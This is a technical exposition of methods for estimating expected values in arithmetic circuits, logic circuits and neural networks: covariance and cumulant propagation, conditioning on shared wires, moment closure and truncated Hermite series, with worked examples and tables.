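A chain of squaring gates uses each wire as both factors of the next gate. If a wire has estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and estimated variance $\hat v$, covariance propagation gives its square a mean of $\hat\mu^2+\hat v$ and a variance of $4\hat\mu^2\hat v+2\hat v^2$. Starting from a standard normal input, the results are:

| Wire | Estimated mean | True mean | Estimated variance | True variance |
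|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $z^4$ | 3 | 3 | 16 | 96 |
| $z^8$ | 25 | 105 | 1,088 | 2,016,000 |
| $z^{16}$ | 1,713 | 2,027,025 | 5,087,488 | about $1.9\times10^{17}$ |

The variance estimate becomes inaccurate one gate before the mean estimate does. The estimated mean of $z^{16}$ is about 1,200 times too low, almost entirely because the variance of $z^8$ is underestimated. Correcting the mean of $z^8$ from 25 to 105 would raise the estimated mean of $z^{16}$ only to 12,113.

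The exact variance of a square shows where the error comes from. For a wire $W$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the variance formula for a product gate becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(W^2)=4\mu^2v+2v^2+4\mu\,\kappa(W,W,W)+\kappa(W,W,W,W).$$

Covariance propagation omits the last two terms. For $W=z^2$, the mean is 1, the third cumulant is 8 and the fourth is 48, so the omitted terms add up to $32+48=80$. The estimated variance of $z^4$ is therefore 16 instead of 96, and the same error makes the estimated mean of $z^8$ too low by 80.

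The square of a mean-zero Gaussian has positive third and fourth cumulants because its distribution has a long right tail. For a standard Gaussian $z$, most values of $z^2$ lie below 1, but a few are much larger, and squaring again magnifies those the most.

The errors in the table are all underestimates, and the same is true for any circuit with standard normal inputs and no negative constants. Every wire in such a circuit is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. By the formula for cumulants of products, the joint cumulant of several monomials is a sum over pairings of the inputs. Each pairing contributes 0 or 1, so the cumulant cannot be negative. Cumulants are linear in each argument, so the cumulants of the wires cannot be negative either.

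This means every term in the exact rules for a product gate is non-negative, so leaving some out can only lower the result. Mean propagation and covariance propagation therefore both give lower bounds on the mean of every wire in these circuits. A single constant of $-1$ is enough to remove this guarantee, as the estimate for $z^2(1-z^2)$ showed.

As in earlier examples, a large mean limits the relative error. After three squarings, the estimated mean is about 76% too low for $z^8$ but less than 1% too low for $(10+z)^8$.

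### Shared wires in logic circuits

Logic circuits have the same problem. Their wires carry bits, and the mean of a bit is the probability that it equals 1. An AND gate multiplies two bits $a$ and $b$, an OR gate computes $a+b-ab$, and an XOR gate, which returns 1 when its inputs differ, computes $a+b-2ab$. Mean propagation for bits treats the inputs of each gate as independent.

Christiano and colleagues give a small example with three random input bits. The output is the XOR of two AND gates that have an input in common. Treating everything as independent gives each AND gate a probability of $3/8$, and the output a probability of

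$$\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac58+\tfrac58\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac{30}{64}.$$

The true probability is $2/8$, because the output is 1 only for the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$.

One circuit with these values first computes $x=z_1\text{ XOR }z_3$ and then uses it twice:

$$a=(z_1\text{ OR }z_2)\text{ AND }x,\qquad b=(z_2\text{ OR }z_3)\text{ AND }x.$$

Each of $a$ and $b$ is 1 with probability $3/8$. They are both 1 with probability $16/64$, while independence would give $9/64$, so their covariance is $7/64$. Their XOR is $a + b - 2ab$, so assuming independence makes the estimate for the output too high by $14/64$.

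The sign of the error therefore depends on the gate as well as the covariance. When two bits are positively correlated, the independence estimate is too low for AND and too high for OR and XOR. A circuit with only AND and OR gates satisfies Harris's condition at every gate but can still have errors of both signs.

These errors can be large when the events are rare. Suppose two backup pumps share a power supply, and each pump fails if either its own motor or the supply fails. If each of the three parts fails with probability 1%, each pump fails with probability 1.99%. Treating the pumps as independent gives about a 0.04% chance that both fail. The true chance is about 1%, roughly 25 times higher, because a supply failure stops both pumps.

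Chip designers call a wire that feeds several gates a fan-out. If its branches meet again at a later gate, they call it a reconvergent fan-out, which is another name for a shared subcircuit. In *Probabilistic Treatment of General Combinational Networks*, Parker and McCluskey (1975) gave two algorithms for calculating the probability that a logic circuit outputs 1 from the probability that each input is 1. They used the results to help generate tests for faulty circuits.

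Exact expansion is simpler for bits because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. One can multiply out the circuit, replace every power of an input with the input itself, and only then insert the probabilities. For example, $s(1-s)$ expands to $s-s^2$, which becomes $s-s=0$, the correct answer. But the number of terms can still grow exponentially.

Another approach is to cut the circuit where its branches would reconverge. Savir, Ditlow and Bardell proposed an algorithm that does this but could not show that its results were always correct. *Bounding Signal Probabilities in Combinational Circuits* (Markowsky, 1987) proved that the cuts eventually leave a circuit with no reconvergent fan-out, from which one can estimate the probabilities on every line of the original.

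Cutting a branch discards its connection to the other branches. One can allow for this by letting the cut branch have any probability from 0 to 1 and calculating the resulting interval. In $s(1-s)$, cutting the branch that leads to $1-s$ gives an interval from 0 to $p$, which contains the true answer of 0.

Duplicated calculations can be much harder to recognise than two squares. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a two-layer network built around a pseudorandom function $h$, which is deterministic but has an output that looks like a fair coin flip. The first layer passes on $x$ and $h(x)$, and the second calculates $h(x)$ again and returns 1 if the two results agree.

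The network computes $h(x)$ twice and checks whether the results agree, so it always returns 1. An estimator that cannot analyze the structure of $h$ has to treat $h(x)$ as independent of $x$, so it models the first result as a fair coin flip. It models the second layer's result as another, independent flip, and therefore estimates the probability of agreement as $1/2$. The true covariance of the two copies is $1/4$, the largest possible for two fair bits.

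According to the Alignment Research Center, the underlying problem is that modelling one layer at a time discards information about how each value was computed. This approach also implicitly assumes that the approximation errors in different layers are uncorrelated, which is false if the layers do similar things.

Heavy reuse of wires does not always bias the estimate. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles data into 256 bits, reuses its intermediate values many times. Treating the inputs to each of its operations as independent still gives an estimate that essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random and the output bits are unbiased. Christiano and colleagues find this estimate plausible enough that they would regard a substantial correction to it as a major development in code-breaking. But the same method would fail completely on a circuit that calculates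 SHA-256 twice and compares the results.

### Conditioning on the shared wire

If a shared wire $s$ makes the factors $X$ and $Y$ dependent, one can estimate the product separately for each value of $s$ and average the results. To see what this corrects, split the covariance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid s],\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y\mid s)\big].$$

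The bar means "given the value of $s$". The first part is the covariance that comes from changes in $s$, and the second is the covariance that remains when $s$ is fixed. Mean propagation sets both to zero. Conditioning computes the first and assumes only that the second is zero, which is true if $s$ is the only thing the factors share.

If the power supply fails, both pumps fail. If it works, each pump fails independently with probability 1%. The probability that both pumps fail is therefore exactly $0.01+0.99\times0.01^2=0.010099$.

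The mathematician Terence Tao described this method in a 2012 blog post about number theory and called it the "advanced heuristic". When events are obviously correlated and there is no reason to suspect other correlations, he recommended treating them as "conditionally independent, relative to whatever data is causing the correlation". Christiano and colleagues accept this rule but want to make it part of a formal method that covers many kinds of problems.

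The corrections to the twin prime estimate work this way. Half of all numbers are odd, and each odd number has about a $2/\ln N$ chance of being prime, so conditioning on whether $x$ is odd changes the estimated probability from $1/\ln^2N$ to

$$\tfrac12\cdot\left(\frac{2}{\ln N}\right)^2=\frac{2}{\ln^2N}.$$

Conditioning on the remainder of $x$ after division by 3 gives another correction. Of the three possible remainders, only 2 makes both $x$ and $x+2$ indivisible by 3, and numbers not divisible by 3 are $3/2$ times as likely to be prime as numbers in general. This multiplies the estimate by $\tfrac13\cdot(\tfrac32)^2=\tfrac34$. Larger primes give smaller corrections of the same kind.

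A few values of a Gaussian wire are enough to compute the mean of a low-degree polynomial exactly. For a standard normal wire, the values $-\sqrt3$, $0$ and $\sqrt3$, with weights $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac16$, give the correct mean for any polynomial of degree at most five. For the duplicated square, $uv$ equals 9, 0 and 9 at these points, so its weighted average is $\tfrac96+0+\tfrac96=3$. The difference $u-v$ is zero at every point. In general, $q$ points are enough for polynomials of degree up to $2q-1$, so the mean of $z^{16}$ requires nine points.

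Logical formulas are a harder test, because many parts can share variables in different combinations. The Alignment Research Center considers formulas that combine several clauses with AND, where each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. A random assignment satisfies one such clause with probability $7/8$. Its example has three clauses and five variables:

$$(x_1\vee\neg x_3\vee x_4)\wedge(\neg x_2\vee x_3\vee\neg x_5)\wedge(x_2\vee\neg x_4\vee x_5).$$

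Here $\vee$ means OR, $\wedge$ means AND and $\neg$ means NOT. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate that $(7/8)^3$, or about 67%, of assignments satisfy the formula, but only 20 out of 32, or 62.5%, do. The estimate is too high because each pair of clauses contains some variable with opposite signs, so no assignment can violate two clauses at once. Removing all the negations leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it too low, since 23 out of 32 assignments, or about 72%, then satisfy the formula. Every clause is now easier to satisfy as more variables are true, so by Harris's inequality the estimate cannot be too high.

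When a formula has unequal numbers of positive and negated literals, the Alignment Research Center suggests conditioning on the number of true variables. For each possible number, one multiplies together the probabilities of satisfying each clause, then takes a weighted average of these products. For a formula with 100 variables, 100 clauses and no negations, this raises the estimate from about 1.6 in a million to about 200 in a million. But for the five-variable formula without negations, it gives 76%, nearly as far above the true 72% as the original estimate was below it.

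One can also condition on a single variable that appears in many clauses. If a variable appears without negation in 20 clauses, setting it to true satisfies all 20, and setting it to false leaves each with only two literals that could satisfy it. Averaging the estimates for these two cases raises the overall estimate about sevenfold.

### When many wires are shared

Conditioning on $k$ shared bits requires up to $2^k$ cases, which is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. For Gaussian wires with three points each, 20 shared wires require about 3.5 billion combinations, and polynomials of higher degree need more points per wire.

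One often need not fix all the shared wires together. If a wire affects only a small part of the circuit, one can average over it within that part before moving on. The relevant number is then the circuit's treewidth, which measures how far its wiring is from a branching tree.

ProvSQL calculates the probabilities of database query results. According to its *probability evaluation* documentation, if every input appears at most once, the program multiplies probabilities as though the wires were independent, and the result is exact. Its method for circuits with treewidth $w$ can take up to about $2^{w+1}$ times the size of the circuit. ProvSQL allows a treewidth of at most 10, where this factor is 2,048, before switching to a different method.

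Fixing only some of the shared wires is cheaper, but it need not improve the estimate. Take the circuit with $a$ and $b$ above, whose output is 1 with probability $16/64$:

| Wires held fixed | Estimate |
|---|---|
| none | $30/64$ |
| $x$ | $12/64$ |
| $x$ and $z_2$ | $8/64$ |
| $z_1$ and $z_3$ | $16/64$ |

Fixing $x$ makes the estimate much more accurate, but fixing $z_2$ as well makes it less accurate again. When $x$ is 1, $z_1$ and $z_3$ must be opposite, but the method still treats them as independent. Fixing $z_2$ removes another source of dependence that had partly offset this error. If we instead fix $z_1$ and $z_3$, $x$ is determined and $z_2$ no longer affects the output through more than one path, so the estimate is exact.

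Christiano and colleagues expect this kind of setback from any estimator, since a valid observation can move an estimate in the wrong direction by chance. Corrections for different shared wires can also be hard to combine. For logical formulas, the Alignment Research Center considers conditioning on each variable separately and fitting a weighted sum of the resulting estimates. The weighted sum has a lower mean squared error over random formulas than conditioning on the number of true variables, but it can give probabilities below 0 or above 1.

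For the pseudorandom function, the Alignment Research Center hopes to find methods to detect that both layers calculate $h(x)$. One could then represent $h(x)$ by a single coin flip and get the correct probability of 1. This would require modelling all the layers together instead of one at a time.

A joint model of every wire has its own difficulties. It could include only combinations of values that some input produces, which would make its estimate exact for some distribution of inputs. But suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 on all $N$ of its inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, and it is very hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of the function's average is $1/(2N)$, but the restricted model can give a non-zero estimate only if it includes an input that returns 1. Since it is hard to find out whether such an input exists, the model will generally have to estimate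 0.

If the model also includes impossible combinations, it can give wrong estimates for a circuit that checks for them. For example, the network that calculates $h(x)$ twice never finds a mismatch, but a model that allows the two copies to differ gives a mismatch some probability. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests that a good estimator might keep only averages such as means and covariances, even if no actual distribution could have them all. Keeping third-order cumulants as well recovers some of the dependence between shared wires without splitting the calculation into cases.

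## Tracking third and higher cumulants

The covariance rule for a product gate omits one term, the third-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y,W)$. An algorithm that tracks third-order cumulants can include this term, but the rule for updating them contains fourth-order cumulants, and the same pattern continues at higher orders. Christiano and colleagues handle every order with a single rule and call the resulting method cumulant propagation.

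### One rule for every order

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the factors of a product gate and $W_2,\dots,W_r$ any other wires. Then

$$\kappa(XY,W_2,\dots,W_r)=\kappa(X,Y,W_2,\dots,W_r)+\sum_{(A,B)}\kappa(X,W_A)\,\kappa(Y,W_B).$$

The sum runs over every way of splitting the $W$s into a set $A$ that joins $X$ and a set $B$ that joins $Y$. Either set may be empty, so the sum has $2^{r-1}$ terms. With no $W$s, the rule gives the mean of a product, and with one it gives the exact covariance rule. With two it becomes

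$$\begin{aligned}\kappa(XY,V,W)={}&\kappa(X,Y,V,W)+\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\kappa(X,V,W)+\mathbb{E}[X]\,\kappa(Y,V,W)\\&+\kappa(X,V)\,\kappa(Y,W)+\kappa(X,W)\,\kappa(Y,V).\end{aligned}$$

The rule follows from Leonov and Shiryaev's formula for cumulants of products, which sums over the partitions that connect all the groups. Here only the group $\{X,Y\}$ has more than one member. A block containing neither $X$ nor $Y$ would hold only $W$s, unconnected to the rest. Every block must contain $X$ or $Y$, so there are at most two blocks. The partition with one block gives the first term of the rule, and the partitions with two blocks give the sum.

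If the same wire appears several times, each appearance counts separately. *Subspace embeddings with the rerandomized SRHT* (2026), which uses the same formula for products of random signs, gives the example of a sign that occurs twice in one product and once in another. The sign occupies three positions, and the formula sums over partitions of the positions. In $\kappa(z^2,z,z)$, two partitions pair each factor of $z^2$ with one of the single $z$'s. Each of these partitions contributes $1\cdot1$ and all other terms are zero, so the cumulant is 2.

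### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from a list of tuples of wires whose cumulants it will track. To track everything up to order $K$, the list must contain every tuple of at most $K$ wires, including those with repeats. Sort each tuple so that its latest wire comes first, and write it as $(v,w_2,\dots,w_r)$. The rule depends on what kind of wire $v$ is:

- **Constant $c$:** the cumulant is $c$ if $r=1$ and zero otherwise.
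- **Input:** the cumulant is 1 if $r=2$ and $w_2=v$, and zero otherwise.
- **Sum, $v=x_a+x_b$:** the cumulant is $\kappa(x_a,w_2,\dots,w_r)+\kappa(x_b,w_2,\dots,w_r)$.
- **Product, $v=x_ax_b$:** apply the product rule above with $X=x_a$ and $Y=x_b$.

If a tuple on the right-hand side is not on the list, the algorithm treats its cumulant as zero. It returns the estimated mean of the last wire.

The algorithm goes through the list in dictionary order, comparing tuples by their latest wire, then by the next latest, and so on. Each rule replaces one copy of $v$ with earlier wires. This moves the tuple earlier in the order even when it makes the tuple longer, so every value the rule needs is already available.

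These rules correct two apparent errors in the pseudocode of Christiano and colleagues. Its tests for constants and inputs use $N$, the number of tuples on the list, instead of $r$, the number of wires in the tuple. Its product rule also has $x_a$ in both cumulants of each term, which would make the product of the constants 2 and 3 equal to 4.

With $K=1$ the algorithm is mean propagation. With $K=2$ it is almost covariance propagation, but it gives lower variances for products. Covariance propagation expands both copies of $XY$ in $\kappa(XY,XY)$ before setting anything to zero, whereas the recursion expands one copy, which produces the third-order cumulant $\kappa(X,Y,XY)$, and sets that to zero. This leaves only the top line of the exact variance formula, so $z^2$ gets a variance of 0 instead of 2. Tracking third-order cumulants gives the correct value.

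### Why the hierarchy does not close

The first term of the product rule has one more wire than the cumulant on the left-hand side, so for every $K$, an order-$K$ cumulant of a product depends on an order-$(K+1)$ cumulant of its factors.

In a finite circuit, the expansion ends at the inputs, whose cumulants above order two are all zero, but it can pass through very high orders first. For $z^{1024}$, computed with ten squaring gates, it reaches a cumulant of 1,024 copies of $z$.

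The same difficulty arises in physics and chemistry, where equations for the average of a changing quantity often involve the averages of products. *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* (2016), a tutorial review, explains that for non-linear systems the equations for moments of each order depend on moments of higher orders, which gives an infinite hierarchy. Moment closures are methods for cutting off this hierarchy. One of the most popular, called "normal" or "cumulant neglect" closure, sets all cumulants above a chosen order to zero, as cumulant propagation does.

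Another closure in the review sets high-order central moments, the averages of products of deviations, to zero instead. Central moments and cumulants are equal at order three, so both closures give the same approximate covariance rule. Central moments and cumulants differ from order four onwards. For example, the variance of $z^2$ is $\mathbb{E}[z^4]-1$, where $\mathbb{E}[z^4]$ is the fourth central moment of $z$. Setting this moment to zero would give a variance of $-1$, while setting the fourth cumulant to zero gives the correct value of 2.

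Su and Wang (2026) describe cumulant closure as useful when the distribution is close to Gaussian, but warn that existing closures can become inaccurate or unstable when it is far from Gaussian (*Unit-Circle Moment Closure*). In an arithmetic circuit, a few multiplications are enough to make a wire's distribution very far from Gaussian.

### The earlier failures again

Covariance propagation gave two separate copies of $z\cdot z$ a covariance of 0. With $K=3$, the product rule for the second copy, $v=z\cdot z$, gives

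$$\kappa(v,u)=\kappa(u,z,z)+2\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\kappa(u,z)=2+0=2,$$

where $u$ is the first copy. This is correct, and it makes the mean of $uv$ equal to 3 and the mean of $(u-v)^2$ equal to 0. The circuit that computes $z^4$ in two different ways and subtracts the results also comes out right, since both ways now give a mean of 3.

The other example was the product $xy^3$, where $x=z_1+z_2$ and $y=1+z_2$. Covariance propagation gave a mean of 4 instead of 6 because it left out $\kappa(xy,y,y)$. The product rule computes that cumulant from two covariances:

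$$\kappa(xy,y,y)=2\,\kappa(x,y)\,\kappa(y,y)=2.$$

The other terms are zero because $x$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian. At the next gate,

$$\kappa(xy^2,y)=\kappa(xy,y,y)+\mathbb{E}[y]\,\kappa(xy,y)+\mathbb{E}[xy]\,\kappa(y,y)=2+1+1=4,$$

and the mean of $xy^3$ is therefore $4+2\cdot1=6$.

Continuing to multiply by $y$ shows how far each order gets:

| Product | True mean | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ |
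|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy^3$ | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $xy^4$ | 16 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| $xy^5$ | 50 | 16 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| $xy^{10}$ | 26,200 | 512 | 6,688 | 18,280 | 25,000 |

With $K=6$ the estimate for $xy^{10}$ is exact too.

### How many pairings survive

The counting argument for covariance propagation extends to every truncation order $K$. Suppose a circuit multiplies jointly Gaussian, mean-zero factors one after another, and let $P$ be a partial product. The joint cumulant of $P$ with $s$ later factors has order $s+1$. It is a sum over pairings that match exactly $s$ factors of $P$ with those later factors and the remaining factors of $P$ with each other. An algorithm that stops at order $K$ therefore keeps exactly those pairings in which, at every step, at most $K-1$ factors of the partial product are paired with later factors.

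Six factors can be paired in 15 ways. A factor is waiting if it has been multiplied in but its partner has not. In one pairing, at most one factor is waiting at any time. In eight others, the number waiting reaches two but not three. In the remaining six, each of the first three factors pairs with one of the last three, so three are waiting halfway through. Covariance propagation therefore keeps 1 pairing, $K=3$ keeps 9 and $K=4$ keeps all 15. If each factor has variance 1 and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the three estimates of the mean are $\rho^3$, $9\rho^3$ and the correct value, $15\rho^3$.

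| Factors | All pairings | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 105 | 1 | 27 | 81 | 105 |
| 10 | 945 | 1 | 81 | 441 | 825 |

If every factor is the same standard normal $z$, each pairing contributes 1, and the table gives the estimated means of $z^4$, $z^6$, $z^8$ and $z^{10}$. These equal weighted averages over $K$ well-chosen values of $z$. For example, the three weighted points from the previous section give 9 for $z^6$ and 27 for $z^8$, the same as the estimates for $K=3$. So on this chain, tracking one more order of cumulants is equivalent to adding one point to the average.

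The order of multiplication still matters when $K$ is too small. If the circuit reaches $z^8$ by squaring three times, the estimates are 25 for $K=3$, 57 for $K=4$ and 105 for $K=5$. Covariance propagation also gave 25, although $K=3$ tracks many more quantities. With $K=3$, when the algorithm expands $\kappa(z^2,z^2,z^2)$ one copy at a time, it immediately reaches a fourth-order cumulant and sets it to zero. It therefore estimates this third cumulant as 0, when the true value is 8.

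### When the estimate is exact

With independent standard normal inputs, tracking every cumulant up to order $K$ gives the exact mean of any wire whose formal degree is at most $2K-1$. The proof has two parts.

The cumulant of $r$ wires is zero if the sum $D$ of their formal degrees is less than $2(r-1)$. Each wire is a polynomial in the inputs, so the cumulant expands into cumulants of monomials. Each of these is a sum over pairings of input factors that connect all $r$ monomials. A pair links at most two monomials, so connecting all $r$ takes at least $r-1$ pairs, which use $2(r-1)$ factors. The monomials have at most $D$ factors in total, so if $D<2(r-1)$, no such pairing exists.

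Second, the algorithm's rules never increase the total formal degree. Replacing a product by its two factors leaves the total unchanged, because the degree of a product gate is the sum of its factors' degrees. In terms with two cumulants, the total degrees of the two cumulants add up to the original total. Replacing a sum by either of its summands cannot raise the degree.

Suppose the algorithm is computing the mean of a wire of formal degree at most $2K-1$. The first cumulants it reaches above its limit have order $K+1$, and it sets them to zero. The total degree of the wires in such a cumulant is still at most $2K-1$, but a cumulant of $K+1$ wires can be non-zero only if their total degree is at least $2K$. The true value is therefore also zero, so setting the cumulant to zero introduces no error.

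So mean propagation is exact up to degree one, covariance propagation up to degree three, and $K=3$ up to degree five. The bound cannot be improved. When a circuit builds $z^{2K}$ by repeatedly multiplying by $z$, the estimate omits the $K!$ pairings that match each of the first $K$ factors with one of the last $K$. It is therefore too low by $K!$, which is 2 for $z^4$ with $K=2$ and 6 for $z^6$ with $K=3$.

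The condition depends on the formal degree, which can be much higher than the true degree. A circuit that computes $z^8$ in two ways and subtracts the results always returns 0, but its formal degree is 8. The two estimates can differ if $K$ is less than 5. With $K=4$, multiplying by $z$ seven times gives an estimate of 81 and squaring three times gives 57, so the estimated difference is 24.

Each squaring doubles the formal degree, so the required order $K$ roughly doubles too. The mean of $z^{16}$ requires $K=9$, and the mean of $z^{1024}$ requires $K=513$.

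The condition is also looser because the inputs are Gaussian. Other independent inputs can have non-zero cumulants of every order, and a single high-order cumulant can connect many wires. For such inputs, even an algorithm given the cumulants up to order $K$ is guaranteed to be exact only up to formal degree $K$. Covariance propagation, for example, can already be wrong for $z^3$ if the input is skewed.

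### The cost of higher orders

A circuit with $m$ wires has $\binom{m+K}{K}-1$ cumulants of order $K$ or less. For a thousand wires, that is about 500,000 for $K=2$, 168 million for $K=3$ and 42 billion for $K=4$. At a product gate, each order-$r$ cumulant is a sum of $2^{r-1}+1$ terms. For a fixed $K$, the running time therefore grows as $m^K$, while running the circuit once takes about $m$ operations. Tracking third-order cumulants for a thousand wires takes roughly as much computation as running the circuit on a million samples.

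Many of these cumulants may never affect the answer. For example, computing the mean of $z^{20}$ exactly by multiplying by $z$ nineteen times requires $K=11$, but the only cumulants that matter at each gate are the joint cumulants of the partial product with zero to ten copies of $z$. These total about 200 numbers, whereas sampling needed about 75 million runs for a typical error of 10%.

The list of tuples lets the user reduce the computation in this way. Christiano and colleagues say the running time can be reduced to roughly the square of the list's length. Without this improvement, a single tuple of 40 wires would require a sum over about 550 billion splits, but a split contributes only if the cumulants on both sides are on the list and non-zero. They report that tracking higher cumulants continued to improve their estimates in practice, but give no figures.

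### Applying a whole polynomial at once

An algorithm can also truncate less often than after every multiplication. In a neural network, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies an activation function $\phi$ to each sum. When $\phi$ is a polynomial, the "polynomial algorithm" of Wu and colleagues treats it as a single step, even though an arithmetic circuit would need several product gates to compute it.

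For a polynomial $\phi(t)=\sum_k a_kt^k$, the linearity of cumulants gives

$$\kappa\big(\phi(Z_1),\dots,\phi(Z_r)\big)=\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_r}a_{k_1}\cdots a_{k_r}\;\kappa\big(Z_1^{k_1},\dots,Z_r^{k_r}\big).$$

The formula for cumulants of products then expresses each cumulant on the right as a sum over connected partitions. (The step-by-step description of the algorithm omits the word "connected", but the lemma it relies on requires it.)

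The algorithm starts with the inputs' covariance matrix and repeats three steps for each layer:

1. It multiplies the weight matrix into each index of every tracked cumulant, which gives the cumulants of the weighted sums.
2. It uses the formula above to compute the cumulants of the activations, with untracked cumulants set to zero.
3. It keeps the results up to order $K$. If $K$ is odd, it also keeps one number that summarises order $K+1$.

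In the earlier example, two cubes have covariance $9\rho+6\rho^3$. When a circuit computes the cubes by successive multiplications, cumulant propagation estimates this covariance as $\rho$ for $K=2$ and $9\rho$ for $K=3$, and becomes exact only at $K=4$. The polynomial algorithm is exact with $K=2$ because it combines all six factors in a single step before setting anything to zero.

The disadvantage is the number of terms. For a cubic activation, the leading term of a covariance involves six factors, which have 203 partitions before removing the disconnected ones. A third-order cumulant involves nine factors with 21,147 partitions, and a fourth-order cumulant involves twelve with about 4.2 million. These numbers do not depend on the width of the network, but they grow quickly with the degree of the activation. Wu and colleagues use the polynomial algorithm mainly to simplify their proofs.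 For practical use, they have a version based on Hermite polynomials, which can omit the less important terms and also works for non-polynomial activations.

The reason for dropping high-order cumulants in wide random networks does not apply to arithmetic circuits. In a wide network with random weights, each weighted sum combines many small contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian. If the network has width $n$, the mean square of an order-$r$ cumulant of these sums over the random weights is typically of order $n^{1-r}$, but it is of order $n^{2-r}$ when every neuron appears an even number of times in the cumulant.

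For a target mean squared error of order $n^{-K}$, most cumulants of order $K+1$ are small enough to drop. Some are too large to drop only when $K$ is odd, and the extra number tracked in that case is their sum. For $K=1$, it is the sum of the variances in a layer.

Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches this target in about $n^{K+1}$ operations for a fixed depth. The same computation would allow about $n^{K-1}$ samples, with a mean squared error of order $n^{-(K-1)}$. So each extra order multiplies the computation by $n$ and divides the mean squared error by $n$. For $K\ge3$, storing the highest-order cumulants in factorized form saves another factor of $n$ without changing the estimates.

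An arithmetic circuit has no width parameter that makes its high-order cumulants small, and the cumulants of $z^2$ grow with the order. The exactness condition can justify stopping at order $K$ instead, but only for circuits of low formal degree.

### Choosing what to drop

Cumulant propagation up to a fixed order drops terms based on their order alone. In a long product, it discards every term with $K$ or more unpaired factors, even if the circuit is about to multiply in the factors that would pair with them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a more selective approach for products of random functions. It also multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the partial product after each step, but it accounts for which factors are likely to come next.

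Call the product so far $g$ and the product of the remaining factors $f$. The aim is to replace $g$ by a simpler function $\tilde g$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[f\tilde g]\approx\mathbb{E}[fg].$$

Given the distribution from which $f$ is drawn, one can find a set of basic functions and rank them by how large $f$'s component along each one tends to be. The method keeps the components of $g$ along the highest-ranked functions and drops the rest, since $f$ is unlikely to have large components along the others.

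The Alignment Research Center applied this to counting the assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, finding the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of several random planes, and estimating the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. The method roughly matched or outperformed sampling for the formulas and the planes, up to logarithmic factors, but was further behind for the permanents. Researchers have generally been able to calculate the ranking only for problems with enough symmetry, which an arbitrary arithmetic circuit may not have.

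## When a wire is multiplied by itself: exact variances and their measured effect

For a standard normal input $z$, covariance propagation correctly gives $z^2$ a variance of 2, while cumulant propagation with $K=2$ gives 0 because it drops $\kappa(z,z,z^2)$. Cumulant propagation then treats $z^2$ as a constant and estimates the mean of $z^4$ as 1 instead of 3.

Cutting off the Hermite series too early gives the same zero. For the variance of a function $\phi(z)$, the earlier series for covariances becomes

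$$\mathrm{Var}\,\phi(z)=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac1{k!}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(k)}(z)\big]^2.$$

For $\phi(z)=z^2$, the first term is the square of the average slope, $\mathbb{E}[2z]^2=0$, and the second is $\tfrac12\cdot2^2=2$. Keeping only the first term means replacing $z^2$ with its best linear approximation, which is a constant.

For most functions, the first term of the series misses only part of the variance. ReLU, an activation function often used in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average slope is $\tfrac12$, so the first term is $(\tfrac12)^2=0.25$. The true variance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$, so the first term misses 27% of it.

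### Why width does not help

Wu and colleagues worked out the effect of such errors in wide random networks, where each weight is an independent normal variable with variance $2/n$ and $n$ is the width. In the first layer, the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k W_{ik}W_{jk}$. Its $n$ terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so its typical size is $2/\sqrt n$. The variance of neuron $i$ is $\sum_k W_{ik}^2$, whose terms are all positive and add up to about 2 at any width.

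At width 256, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 0.125 before the activation. At that covariance, using only the first term of the series gives an error of about 2% in the covariance of their ReLU outputs. This error shrinks as the network gets wider, but the 27% error in each neuron's variance does not.

The two kinds of error also add up differently in the next layer, where the variance of neuron $i$ is

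$$\sum_{j,k}W_{ij}W_{ik}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k).$$

Errors in the covariances of different neurons are multiplied by weights of random sign, so they mostly cancel. Errors in the variances add up, because they all have the same sign (every omitted term is a square) and their weights $W_{ij}^2$ are positive. In the second layer, the typical variance is about 1.36, but an algorithm that keeps only the first term estimates 1.00. For a neuron whose weighted sum has mean zero, it then estimates an average ReLU output of 0.40 instead of 0.47, regardless of the network's width.

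*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) also computes the covariances between different neurons exactly, which makes little difference in wide random networks.

### Power cumulants and the extra trace

Wu and colleagues compute the variances exactly with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of distinct variables, such as $\kappa(X^2)$ or $\kappa(X^2,Y)$. The order of a power cumulant is the sum of its exponents. Ordinary cumulants with repeated variables follow from them:

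$$\kappa(X,X)=\kappa(X^2)-\kappa(X)^2,\qquad\kappa(X,X,Y)=\kappa(X^2,Y)-2\,\kappa(X)\,\kappa(X,Y).$$

This helps because if $X=\phi(Z)$, then $X^2=\phi(Z)^2$ is also a function of $Z$. When $Z$ is Gaussian, the mean of $X^2$ is a one-dimensional integral that includes every term of the series. For example, if $\phi(z)=z^2$ and $Z$ is standard Gaussian, the variance of $X$ is $\mathbb{E}[Z^4]-\mathbb{E}[Z^2]^2=3-1=2$.

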